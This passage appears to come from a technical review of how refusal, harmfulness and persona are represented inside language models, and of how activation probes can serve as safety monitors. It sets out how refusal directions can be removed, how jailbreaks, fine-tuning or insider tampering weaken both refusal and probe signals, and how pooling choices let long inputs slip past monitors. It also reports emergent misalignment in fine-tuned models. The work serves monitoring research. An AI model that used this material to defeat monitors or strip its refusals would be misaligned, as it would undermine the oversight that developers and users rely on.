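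### Several directions that control the same refusals

Even for harmful requests alone, more than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for directions that control refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests largely unchanged. They used optimization instead of the difference between averages, and found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more, and every direction in it should control refusal.

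Every model tested had cones with up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit. Larger models may support larger cones because their activations have more entries (1,536 in the smallest Qwen model tested and 5,120 in the largest), which leaves more room for perpendicular directions.

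Different methods can therefore find refusal directions that have very little in common. Wollschläger and colleagues searched only directions perpendicular to the difference in means and still found one that controlled refusal. The difference in means also seems to pick up things other than refusal. Removing it from Gemma 2 9B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing an optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7.

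Perpendicular directions can still affect one another, because later layers may compute one from the other. When the researchers removed an optimized direction, the activations' similarity to the difference in means also fell in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still affected refusal, although each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they influence different parts of the mechanism.

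If an insider tampers with a model that a company still monitors, independence between directions matters more than the angle between them. A probe perpendicular to a deleted direction may lose its signal at later layers, but a probe along an independent direction should keep most of it. This is an inference, because Wollschläger and colleagues did not test probes. Their optimization used the same target answers for every direction, and it may have found directions that disrupt refusal but that the model rarely uses. They did show that changing a prompt can lower the projection on one of the independent directions, so ordinary text input can affect it.

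The cones are consistent with the findings of Arditi and colleagues, because many more directions may be able to control refusal than an experimenter needs. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measured how many are needed in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For harmful requests, one direction was enough, and using two, three or five brought little improvement.

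They also found that directions computed by different methods worked about equally well. One method, principal component analysis, subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless activations, which defines the usual refusal direction, and finds the direction along which the remaining differences vary most. This direction still controlled refusal reliably in Qwen, but not in Llama. The two directions may be similar if harmful requests differ mainly in how far they shift activations along the usual one.

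The result changed when the models were instructed to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions could not reliably control this kind of refusal. Removing them had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers less coherent. Removing the safety direction did little to stop these refusals either. The five directions may have failed partly because Wang and colleagues computed them at the end of completed answers, so they may describe a finished refusal better than the decision to refuse.

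So a model can refuse through a mechanism that its safety direction barely affects. This might help explain why standing instructions protected refusal in the Llama-2 models. However, when Wang and colleagues also tried an instruction to refuse only harmful requests, removing one direction still suppressed refusal.

Most of the models in these studies are small by current standards. But Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) found in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* that a single direction still carries much of the refusal behavior in a 320-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

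### Refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and that text becomes part of its input. Its refusals can therefore depend on the text as well as on a direction in the activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated these two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by shifting activations away from refusal and varying what happened to the chain of thought. The experiments used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses.

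| Activations shifted away from refusal? | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew during the shift | 94% |
| No | Copied from the shifted run | 48% |

The original chain of thought made refusal harder to suppress. The model answered 39% of the requests with it and 70% without it. The new text also had an effect by itself, since the model answered almost half of the requests after reading it with unaltered activations (last row). Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the chain of thought.

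The study covered only one model, and the shift's effect varied with the layer where it was applied. The automatic classifier agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 answers in a separate check, so small differences between conditions may mean little, but the gap between 39% and 94% is large. A probe that reads activations only at the end of the request would miss whatever the chain of thought adds later, so a developer could also probe the reasoning tokens or have a second monitor read the text.

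### Directions for character

Post-training also teaches a model to act as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B represent this character. They had each model play 275 roles, averaged its activations over the answers in each role, and looked for the main directions in which these averages varied. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation.

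The leading direction was very similar across the models. It separated roles such as evaluator and consultant from fantastical ones such as ghost and bard. The researchers define the Assistant Axis as the model's mean activation in its default character minus its mean activation over the other roles, and this vector closely resembles the leading direction. Pre-training may supply much of the structure, since Gemma's base model had nearly identical main directions when given the same texts.

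Pushing activations toward the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful answers to prompts that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona. Yet the axis carries only part of the information that separates safe characters from unsafe ones. The angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Across many roles, the projection onto the axis during the first turn of a conversation correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn.

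Lu and colleagues came close to building a runtime monitor by tracking the projection through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The projection stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding and writing tasks but drifted out of that range in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They also tested activation capping, which raises the projection to a fixed floor whenever it falls below that floor. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests.

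A threshold that works for capping may be useless for an alarm. Lu and colleagues set the capping threshold at roughly the average projection of ordinary assistant answers, so perhaps half of those answers would fall below it. Capping adjusts them only slightly, but an alarm would flag them all. A lower threshold might work better for an alarm, but it could still flag many users who are upset or curious about AI. The researchers did not measure the error rates of such a monitor.

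Persona vectors apply a similar method to single traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as a difference between mean activations and lists monitoring among its uses. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes work that computed vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by prompting a model to show or suppress each trait. The work used these vectors to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. This makes them plausible candidates for monitoring, but it doesn't establish that each trait occupies one direction, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector, however many directions the trait occupies.

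### Do misaligned models share a direction?

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that cause it. The feature that pushed the original model most strongly toward misalignment activated strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the paper calls it a "toxic persona" feature.

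If different harmful datasets all moved a model along one direction, a single probe could detect the resulting misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned on different data did share roughly one direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the similarity for advice and chat datasets, but not for code. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The direction from insecure code had a similarity of −0.04 with the medical direction and 0.18 with the financial one.

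Changing the format of the data without changing its content altered the direction. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from the original medical data and the direction from the same data rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46. This fits the evidence from Kim, Jung and colleagues that the format of an answer strongly shapes the gradient. A probe trained on models misaligned by one style of data might therefore miss misalignment caused by another.

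Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. An Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues also tested how well these directions predict behavior, which is closer to what a monitor has to do. They changed prompts slightly without altering their meaning and checked whether the projection predicted how harmful the answers would become. Across six combinations of model, training data and type of change, the rank correlation between the projection and harmfulness ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction they fitted to graded answers from each fine-tuned model did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, so a direction that changes behavior well is not necessarily the best one for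 predicting it. But fitting this direction requires labeled answers from a model that is already misaligned, and the researchers did not build an alarm from either direction.

Concentration can also appear in attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each version, they computed one misalignment direction and ranked 368 heads by how far each one moved activations toward it. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three versions.

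Replacing the contributions of the top five heads with those from the original model lowered the share of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical version, from 51% to 13% in the financial one, and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Random heads from the same layers had much less effect. Some misalignment remained in every version, so the five heads do not carry all of it. The final test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found similar directions for that kind of data, so the overlap might shrink with more varied data. Haseeb and Tahir did not use the direction or the heads for monitoring.

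### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a readable direction in a model's activations, even on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the seven base models they came from, which had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The training data ranged from false facts about baking to harmful financial advice. The researchers ran both versions of each model on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens, which gave one vector per position.

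The vectors showed what the models had learned. When the researchers translated them into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the leading tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model and type of data. The researchers then gave this information to an auditing agent, a language model used to work out what another model was trained to do. The agent identified the broad training objective for 91% of the fine-tuned models after at most five exchanges with them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

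This tool audits a whole model and would be hard to turn into a runtime monitor for individual requests. The vector describes an average shift that appears on unrelated text. If the shift were the same for every request, a probe along it would add the same amount to the scores of harmful and harmless requests, leaving AUROC unchanged. The comparison also requires the original model, while an ordinary probe needs only the deployed one.

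Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting on data that all share a theme. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data, and in two of the three models tested it improved predictions on ordinary text. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the auditing agents could no longer reliably identify the objective. Broad chat fine-tuning left little or no detectable trace. The strong directions in narrowly trained models are poor evidence of how ordinary post-training changes a model, and a developer who tests a detector on such models may overestimate how well it works on others. Refusal in broadly trained chat models can still depend on one direction. That direction measures a difference between requests, which an average shift on unrelated text would not reveal.

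## Interventions: recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate

A monitor that reads a model's recognition of harm can keep working when refusal fails only if the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues looked for this separation in Llama and Qwen chat models.

### Two tokens with different information

Zhao and colleagues note that a model may stop refusing a request it otherwise refuses if the closing marker is missing from the formatting tokens after the user's instruction. This suggests that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has read the whole instruction. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last formatting token before the answer.

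Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so on ordinary requests a signal for harm looks the same as a signal for refusal. To distinguish them, the researchers collected cases where a model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They then checked whether the activations in these cases were closer to those for correctly refused harmful requests or to those for correctly answered harmless ones.

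| Request | Model's response | Closest group at the last instruction token | Closest group at the last formatting token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answers | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless | Refuses | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but a few tokens later they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

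### Steering tests that tell the directions apart

A low cosine similarity doesn't show that two directions have different functions, especially when they come from different tokens. Zhao and colleagues therefore added each direction to a model's activations. Adding either made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two.

They then designed a test in which recognizing harm and refusing call for opposite words. After the user's request, the prompt asks whether the request could cause harm, and the model must reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No".

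The result for the harmfulness direction is fairly convincing, because a vector that merely triggered refusals would not make a model say "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is the correct answer about a cake but also a word of refusal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request also produces "No". The direction may just push the model toward negative words, in which case the reply is weak evidence of whether the model's judgment of the request has changed.

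Removing the refusal direction tests more directly what the model still understands without it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports this test on OLMo-3-7B. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score for judging right and wrong barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). A linear probe for moral content still had 100% accuracy. But the probe also scored 100% at every training checkpoint, so it could have missed a modest loss of information, and moral content in stories differs from the harmfulness of a request. The judgment score is better evidence that the model's understanding remains when refusal is removed.

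The separation is only partial, since refusal has to depend on something that tracks harm. To find out what, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping more of the moral information had a larger effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once the swap included a single harm direction. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral information. This detailed test covered one model, and a simpler version suggested that Llama-3.1-8B uses broader moral content when it refuses.

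Producing harmful text also seems to be partly separate from recognizing harm and refusing. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models wrote far less harmful content after researchers pruned the weights most responsible for it, but could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Refusal and harmful generation could each be impaired while leaving the other intact. Refusal depended on a short run of consecutive layers, whereas harmful generation was spread over more layers.

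### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues also measured the harmfulness and refusal signals on prompts that had jailbroken their models through adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal was still large for some kinds of attack.

Latent Guard is a monitor that classifies a request by whether its activation lies closer to the harmful or the harmless group. Across the attack types, it performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model fine-tuned to classify unsafe content. Its largest reported advantage was on persuasion prompts. Of those that had succeeded against Qwen2, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

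The monitor missed a quarter of the persuasion attacks. Because all the persuasion prompts were harmful, the 75% detection rate doesn't measure how many false alarms ordinary traffic would cause.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the models' internal harmfulness signal hardly changed. This matters mainly for a company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted models, because a probe that reads this signal could still work after a customer's training data had removed the model's refusals.

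Other researchers, using different attacks, have also found that models can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), an attack cut a small Qwen model's refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%. A harm probe still gave the harmful prompts that the model answered an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless prompts. The high score is partly due to the setup, because the attack acts after the model has read the request. A weaker version of the attack gave a fairer test, since the model refused some prompts and answered others. In that test, the probe's score predicted which prompts the model would answer with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. Refusal is therefore somewhat less likely when the harm signal is weak, and the two signals tend to fail together more often than independent ones would.

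Results were similar for attacks spread over several turns of conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that, in most settings, directions computed at the instruction separated harmful from harmless conversations better than directions computed at the later formatting tokens. It describes the two kinds of representation as partially distinct.

### Detection, routing and output

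Political censorship offers another way to study the gap between recognizing a subject and acting on it, because models from different companies respond very differently to the same questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested nine open-weight models from five companies on questions about subjects that are sensitive in China and matched questions about other subjects.

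Frank divides the process into three stages. In detection, the activations for sensitive questions become different from those for ordinary ones. Routing is the learned link from that difference to a way of responding, such as refusing, evading or answering. Output is the response itself. Frank inferred these stages from experiments and acknowledges that other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

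All the models detected the sensitive questions, but they routed them to different kinds of answers. Human reviewers labelled 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to Chinese-language questions as propaganda, 88% of GLM-4-9B's as accurate, and 59% of those from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as evasive. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused about 19% in Chinese. Yi-1.5-9B detected political content but refused none of the questions in English and only 6% in Chinese, which Frank takes as a case of detection without routing.

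The internal directions also varied between models. In four of the five models that Frank compared, the direction for political sensitivity was nearly perpendicular to the direction for ordinary safety refusals. In GLM-4-9B, their cosine similarity reached 0.93 at an early layer with a narrow set of political questions, but was only 0.16 with a broader set. Qwen's political direction had almost no similarity to GLM's, and removing Qwen's direction from GLM did not reduce refusals. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe for one model will work on another, or that two policies that are separate in one model will be separate in others.

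To test whether the political direction affected behavior, Frank removed it from four models, and their refusals disappeared. The edit also damaged factual knowledge in Qwen3-8B. Across a range of edit strengths, 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The other three models made no such substitutions, and Frank concludes that removal restored accurate answers in them. But the accurate share of their answers rose only from 47% to 53%, or from 15 to 17 of 32 answers.

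Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the parts that do the routing, this time for refusals of harmful requests as well as for censorship. In Qwen3-8B, the detection signal formed in layers 15 and 16. An attention head in layer 17 appeared to start the routing, and later heads strengthened the push toward refusal. Disabling the layer-17 head weakened five of the six later heads tested. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B had a similar arrangement in different places. But disabling the starting head in Phi-4-mini left all 30 test refusals in place, and editing 26 heads still left 18. Routing may begin in a small part of the model, but refusal in Phi-4-mini did not depend on that part alone.

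### When refusals disappear but control remains

A company can change the routing between versions of a model. On 16 Chinese-language political questions, Frank found that refusals in the Qwen family fell from 25% in Qwen3-8B to zero in two Qwen3.5 models, while the answers' slant toward the Chinese government's position rose from 4.83 to 5.00 on a five-point scale. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that censorship had ended.

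The evidence for a trend is weak. A rate of 25% is only four questions, and the even older Qwen2.5-7B refused only one. Another language model graded the slant, and in a related task that grader labelled answers evasive far more often than a human did. Still, the newest models clearly did not become neutral when they stopped refusing.

This separation matters when developers label a probe's training data. If they label requests by whether the current model refuses them, the probe learns to predict that model's refusals. If the next version gives cautious partial answers instead of refusing, the probe may stop flagging those requests even though they are just as dangerous. Labels based on the content of the request avoid this problem, but someone has to judge that content.

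### How a probe can pass a test it should fail

Frank first found that a probe's accuracy on its own training data is almost uninformative. Probes separated 24 sensitive questions from 24 matched ones with 100% accuracy at every layer tested. But probes trained to distinguish food from technology also reached 100%, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B.

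A probe that reproduces 48 labels exactly has to satisfy 48 equations of the form w·x = y, one for each question. It has 4,096 weights to adjust, one for each number in an activation. A solution exists for any set of labels, as long as none of the 48 activations is a weighted sum of the others. For the two-dimensional activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the weights (y₁, y₂) reproduce any labels y₁ and y₂.

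Accuracy on questions held out of the training data was more informative. It was about 50%, or chance, with shuffled labels and 73% to 100% with the true labels across eight models. In a stricter test, Frank trained on five political topics and tested on the sixth, and accuracy was 94% to 100% at each model's best layer. However, choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the accuracy of some models. GLM-4-9B scored 95% at its best layer but averaged 79% over a band of layers chosen in advance.

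Even held-out data can mislead if the harmful and harmless examples differ in style. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests relied heavily on instructional phrasing and trigger words. In one set of tests, controlling for such patterns reduced accuracy from at least 99% to between 18% and 37%. Similarly, the harm probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful prompts phrased like its training data, but only 0.49 to harmful prompts phrased differently. Training on a wider mix of harmful prompts made the probe more sensitive, but false positives on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 12% to 64%.

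The harmfulness direction may partly reflect which token ends the instruction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed the direction at that token in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the token's identity explained the projections. If harmful examples tend to end in one kind of word or punctuation mark and harmless ones in another, a probe can separate them without detecting harm. High probe accuracy at this position is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognizes harm. This doesn't overturn the steering results of Zhao and colleagues, since changing a model's answer from "No" to "Certainly" takes more than a punctuation signal. Comparing only harmful and harmless requests that end in the same token would help test for this problem.

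Small samples can also distort estimates of how similar two directions are. Frank estimated a cosine similarity of 0.83 between Yi's political and safety directions with eight pairs of prompts, but 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, and argues that researchers should also change the direction to see whether behavior changes, then examine how the model fails. For a runtime monitor, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of request seems more important than proof that the model uses the direction. A probe can be useful without such proof, but a developer who expects it to keep working after an attack on refusal needs to know how the probe's direction is connected to refusal.

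### Attacks that lower the harmfulness signal itself

Latent Guard depends on the harmfulness signal staying intact during an attack, but many attacks change it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had already found that successful jailbreaks lowered the signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models tested. However, the types of attack that lowered it most were not the most successful, so making a request seem less harmful is probably only one way for an attack to work.

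Chua and colleagues examined this with three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, measuring both signals at layer 27 in successful jailbreaks. Attacks that assigned the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place, as Latent Guard requires. Attacks that repeatedly reworded the request pushed the harmfulness signal below its level for harmless prompts, while the refusal direction remained active. Requests disguised as code suppressed both signals and looked much like harmless prompts.

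The rewording result is strange because the model complied even though its refusal direction was active. It may mean that a projection at such a late layer poorly predicts whether the model will refuse. A monitor at the wrong layer of Llama could also measure refusal instead of harmfulness, because the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated only in later layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they were well separated through most of the network.

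The harmfulness signal often returned once the model began to answer. When Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each response, both signals were about as strong for the persona and rewording attacks as for ordinary harmful answers. For the code attack, they were weaker but still distinguishable from those for harmless answers. A probe on response tokens could therefore catch some attacks that a probe on the request misses.

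In reasoning models, the harmfulness signal can also fall partway through the chain of thought. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied a model that sometimes reasoned its way into complying with harmful requests, and the signal dropped at the sentences where it did so. The drop was similar in size whichever tokens the researchers used to define the direction, but the starting level differed. Before the chain of thought began, the same harmful requests looked safe along a direction computed from response tokens and clearly unsafe along one computed from prompt tokens. A threshold chosen for one direction could therefore fail completely with the other.

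### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues concluded that attacks exploit the gap between recognizing harm and refusing, so they trained models to close it. Their method, HARC, measures p_harm, the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction. It measures p_ref in the same way at a formatting token, using the refusal direction. On a harmful request, the coupling loss is

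L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target level. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, and training raises only the refusal signal. On harmless requests, the loss penalizes either signal for rising above zero. HARC applies the same losses to the averaged response tokens. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and another term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

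Training couples the two signals by raising both on the same requests and lowering both on the others, though nothing in this loss links them directly. The directions move as the model changes, so the researchers recomputed them every 200 steps.

The following table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. It covers four kinds of attack, as well as wrongful refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

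| Model | Training | Attacks that succeed, average | Code attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43% | 35% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 16% | 46% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9% | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 63% | 42% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 26% | 51% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13% | 34% | 3% |

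HARC made attacks much less successful without making the models more likely to refuse these harmless prompts, and average scores on general capability tests hardly changed. Some of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may come from the term that preserves answers to harmless requests, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling.

The code attack remained the hardest to stop. Chua and colleagues attribute this to its activations being nearly perpendicular to both directions, which they say leaves the coupling loss with almost no gradient. But the gradient of a cosine similarity c with respect to an activation h has length √(1 − c²)/‖h‖, which is largest when the activation is perpendicular to the direction. A likelier explanation is that the training data contained few requests of this kind, so the model never learned to treat them as harmful.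 Either way, training on a signal the model already has won't help much with requests that it represents as harmless.

### Does coupling cost the monitor its independence?

After HARC training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them. This could undo Latent Guard's advantage, which is that it can work when refusal fails. Chua and colleagues did not test a monitor on their models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

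Suppose a monitor on the original Llama model catches 75% of the attacks that get past refusal. Since 43% get past, about 11% would escape both safeguards. With HARC, only 9% get past refusal. Even if coupling made the monitor so dependent on refusal that it caught none of these, 9% would escape, slightly less than the original 11%. If the monitor still caught 75% of them, only about 2% would escape. Coupling might also improve the monitor on some attacks, because it moved the persona and rewording prompts into the region of ordinary harmful requests. Against users who can only write prompts, the improvement in refusal therefore seems to outweigh the loss of independence, at least for fixed attacks. Chua and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers who know about the coupling.

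Coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions can weaken monitoring if someone can alter the model. Suppose a harmful request moves the activation 10 units along the harmfulness direction, and an insider deletes the refusal direction. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a probe along the harmfulness direction still scores 10 × (1 − 0.1²) = 9.9. If coupling has raised the similarity to 0.8, the score falls to 10 × (1 − 0.8²) = 3.6, which may be below the alarm threshold.

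Fine-tuning poses a similar risk. Chua and colleagues found that about 160 harmful examples were enough to break HARC. Zhao and colleagues report that in ordinary models, such training removes refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal largely intact. Nobody has yet shown that this remains true once the two signals are coupled, and training that lowers the refusal signal could then plausibly lower the harmfulness signal too.

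A developer might avoid some of this by coupling the directions in late layers and running the monitor on earlier ones. HARC changed the alignment very little in layers before the trained band (layers 25 to 28 in Llama), so the layers just before that band might keep a separate harmfulness signal. Layer 12 would be a poor choice, though, because the two directions were already closely aligned there before coupling.

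## Probes as monitors: design, accuracy and cost

A probe scores each token, but a monitor has to make one decision about the whole request, which may be a sentence or a million tokens long. The rule for combining the token scores is called pooling. Two probes that use the same direction can perform very differently if they pool the scores differently.

### From token scores to one decision

Suppose a request has n tokens, and a linear probe gives token j the score s_j = w·x_j. The simplest rule, mean pooling, averages the scores:

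mean = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens works poorly on long inputs. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that score 10 each, while every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the mean is 4.5. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same request gives a mean of −0.998, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request.

Taking the maximum score solves this problem, because the result is 10 in both prompts. But a long harmless prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm than a short one. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens behave independently, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off an alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time.

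Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, proposed a compromise, an exponential moving average. It starts at m_0 = 0 and updates at each token:

m_j = α s_j + (1 − α) m_{j−1}

The final score is the largest value of the average m_j, with α set to 0.5. A single token that scores 10 among tokens that score 0 raises the average to only 5, while three such tokens in a row raise it to 8.75. The rule therefore gives less weight to an isolated high score than to several in a row.

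An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh most. It computes two numbers for each token, a value v_j and an attention score a_j, each with its own weight vector. The pooled score is

attention = Σ_j exp(a_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(a_j)

If the harmful tokens in the example have values of 10 and attention scores 4 higher than the rest, they receive 98% of the weight in the 40-token prompt, and the pooled score is 9.8. In the 100,000-token prompt, they receive about 1% of the weight, and the score falls to −0.9. Attention probes, too, can therefore miss a harmful request in a long input.

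Rolling-window attention applies the same formula within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the largest result. Any window that lies entirely inside the harmful request scores 10, however long the prompt is. Kramár and colleagues developed this design for Gemini. Their version first passes each activation through a neural network with two layers of width 100, then combines ten attention heads, each with its own weights. They also tested MultiMax, in which each head takes its highest token value and the probe adds these values.

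These designs still need little computation per token. An attention probe can update its pooled score A when token n + 1 arrives:

A_{n+1} = A_n + β (v_{n+1} − A_n)

Here β is the new token's share of all the attention weight so far. Each head needs to store only two numbers, the current score and the total weight, so the compute needed for each update doesn't grow with the length of the conversation.

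### Training data and errors in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues compared these probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to monitor because legitimate security work often resembles an attack. The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, but no long inputs. Each probe used activations from one layer halfway through the model. The researchers trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

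They chose each threshold by minimizing a weighted error on the validation data:

E = Σ_i w_i e_i / Σ_i w_i

Each e_i is the error rate on one kind of data. The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless prompts about security. Flagging 1% of an ordinary traffic set therefore counts as much as missing 10% of an attack set.

The long harmless prompts in the test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made the long attacks by placing harmful requests before, after or near the end of large collections of code. The table gives the main results, and only its last column includes errors on security questions and jailbreaks.

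| Monitor | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected probe) | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
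| Attention | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 15.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |

The published totals don't follow directly from the stated weights. Applying those weights to the error rates gives 12.3% for the mean-pooled linear probe, 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. These three stay in the same order, but other rankings in the table change. For example, the moving-average linear probe comes to about 8.5%, which puts it ahead of the mean-pooled one. The individual error rates are therefore a safer guide than the totals.

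### Short, long and multi-turn inputs

On short prompts, even the simplest probe, a mean-pooled linear probe, does fairly well. It misses 13.7% of attacks, compared with 8.6% for both the selected probe and Flash. On long inputs, the linear probe misses 99%, while the selected probe misses only 3%.

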